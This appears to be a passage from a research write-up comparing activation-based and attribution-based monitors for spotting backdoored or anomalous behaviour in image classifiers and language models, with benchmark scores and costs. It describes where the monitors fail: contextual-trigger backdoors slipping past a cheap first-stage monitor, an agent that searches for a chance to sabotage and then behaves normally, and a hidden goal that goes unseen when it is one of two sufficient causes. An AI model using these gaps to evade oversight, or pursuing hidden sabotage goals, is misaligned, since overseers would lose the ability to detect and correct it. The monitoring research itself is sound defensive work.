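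The score depends on the drops in the attack's success rate and in accuracy on clean images, so a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judged each image as it arrived averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best earlier defense. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. The earlier defenses were designed for backdoors, so these results don't compare functional attribution with general activation monitors.

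Reading activations worked better for detecting ordinary novelty. On a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, nearest-neighbor distance beat the version of functional attribution that scores one input at a time in all four comparisons. Its AUROC was 0.906, compared with 0.865 for functional attribution, when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and the novel images were the more similar ones. A version that examined all the test images together did better on very different images, at 0.939 compared with 0.930, but worse on similar ones.

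Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly on a quirky arithmetic model, where both give the same kinds of answers. But their test had no shift from easy to hard questions, and it used the version that examines all the inputs together. Activation monitors reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition even in Johnston and colleagues' harder test, so the result doesn't show an advantage over them.

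### The cost of a second opinion

Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation monitors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running an activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

If the slower monitor checked only the inputs that the Mahalanobis monitor flagged, it could never catch a case that the Mahalanobis monitor had passed. With the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis monitor would pass most of the attacks unless its threshold were so low that it also flagged most normal requests. Randomly checking some unflagged inputs would give the slower monitor some chance of catching the attacks that the Mahalanobis monitor misses.

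The method also depends on trusted inputs for which the model produced the right answers for the right reasons. On one image classifier, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with backdoored images lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. If a model had always behaved well for the wrong reasons, the entire trusted set could be contaminated.

### Warning signs that had no effect

A monitor that reads all the activations can notice a cause that nobody listed in advance, but it also reacts to harmless differences, as with Bob's prompts on modular addition. Attributions limit the monitor to what affected this output, so it can miss a warning sign that hasn't affected the output yet. For example, an agent might look for a chance to sabotage a task, find none, and complete the work normally. Its activations could still contain evidence of the search, but an attribution monitor that examined only the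 finished work might find nothing unusual.

Attributions can also fail when an output has two sufficient causes. Suppose a model says "yes" if that answer is true or serves a hidden goal, and both conditions hold. Removing either cause leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that removes one at a time assigns no effect to the hidden goal.

Functional attribution falls between the two approaches, because it changes the parameters and so can let a suppressed feature affect the output. In the earlier example of a layer with two activations, a known input has activations of $(4, 0.1)$, a novel one has $(4, 6)$, and the class weights are $(2, 0)$. Attribution patching gives the second activation no effect on the logit, because its weight is zero. But if small random changes affect both weights equally, the second weight is no longer zero, and the changes in the two inputs' logits have a correlation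 of only about 0.58. For two known inputs with activations of $(4, 0.1)$ and $(4, -0.1)$, the correlation would be almost 1. The method can therefore respond to some features that have no effect on the current output, though it can't recover one that the network has discarded.

Activations and attributions have been compared directly on the quirky Mistral and Llama models, and EleutherAI also compared them on image classifiers that an attacker was trying to fool. Activations gave an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier. On one trained to resist such attacks, activations did no better than chance and attributions did slightly better. Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with activation monitors on backdoored language models, but not with attribution patching. Neither group tested its methods against deception probes on models with hidden goals, such as those Hollinsworth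 and colleagues trained.

Such a test could also include newer methods that need no examples of misbehavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that uses only ordinary unlabeled text to compare a suspect model with a reference model free of the hidden behavior. Such a reference model may be hard to find if the behavior arose early in training.
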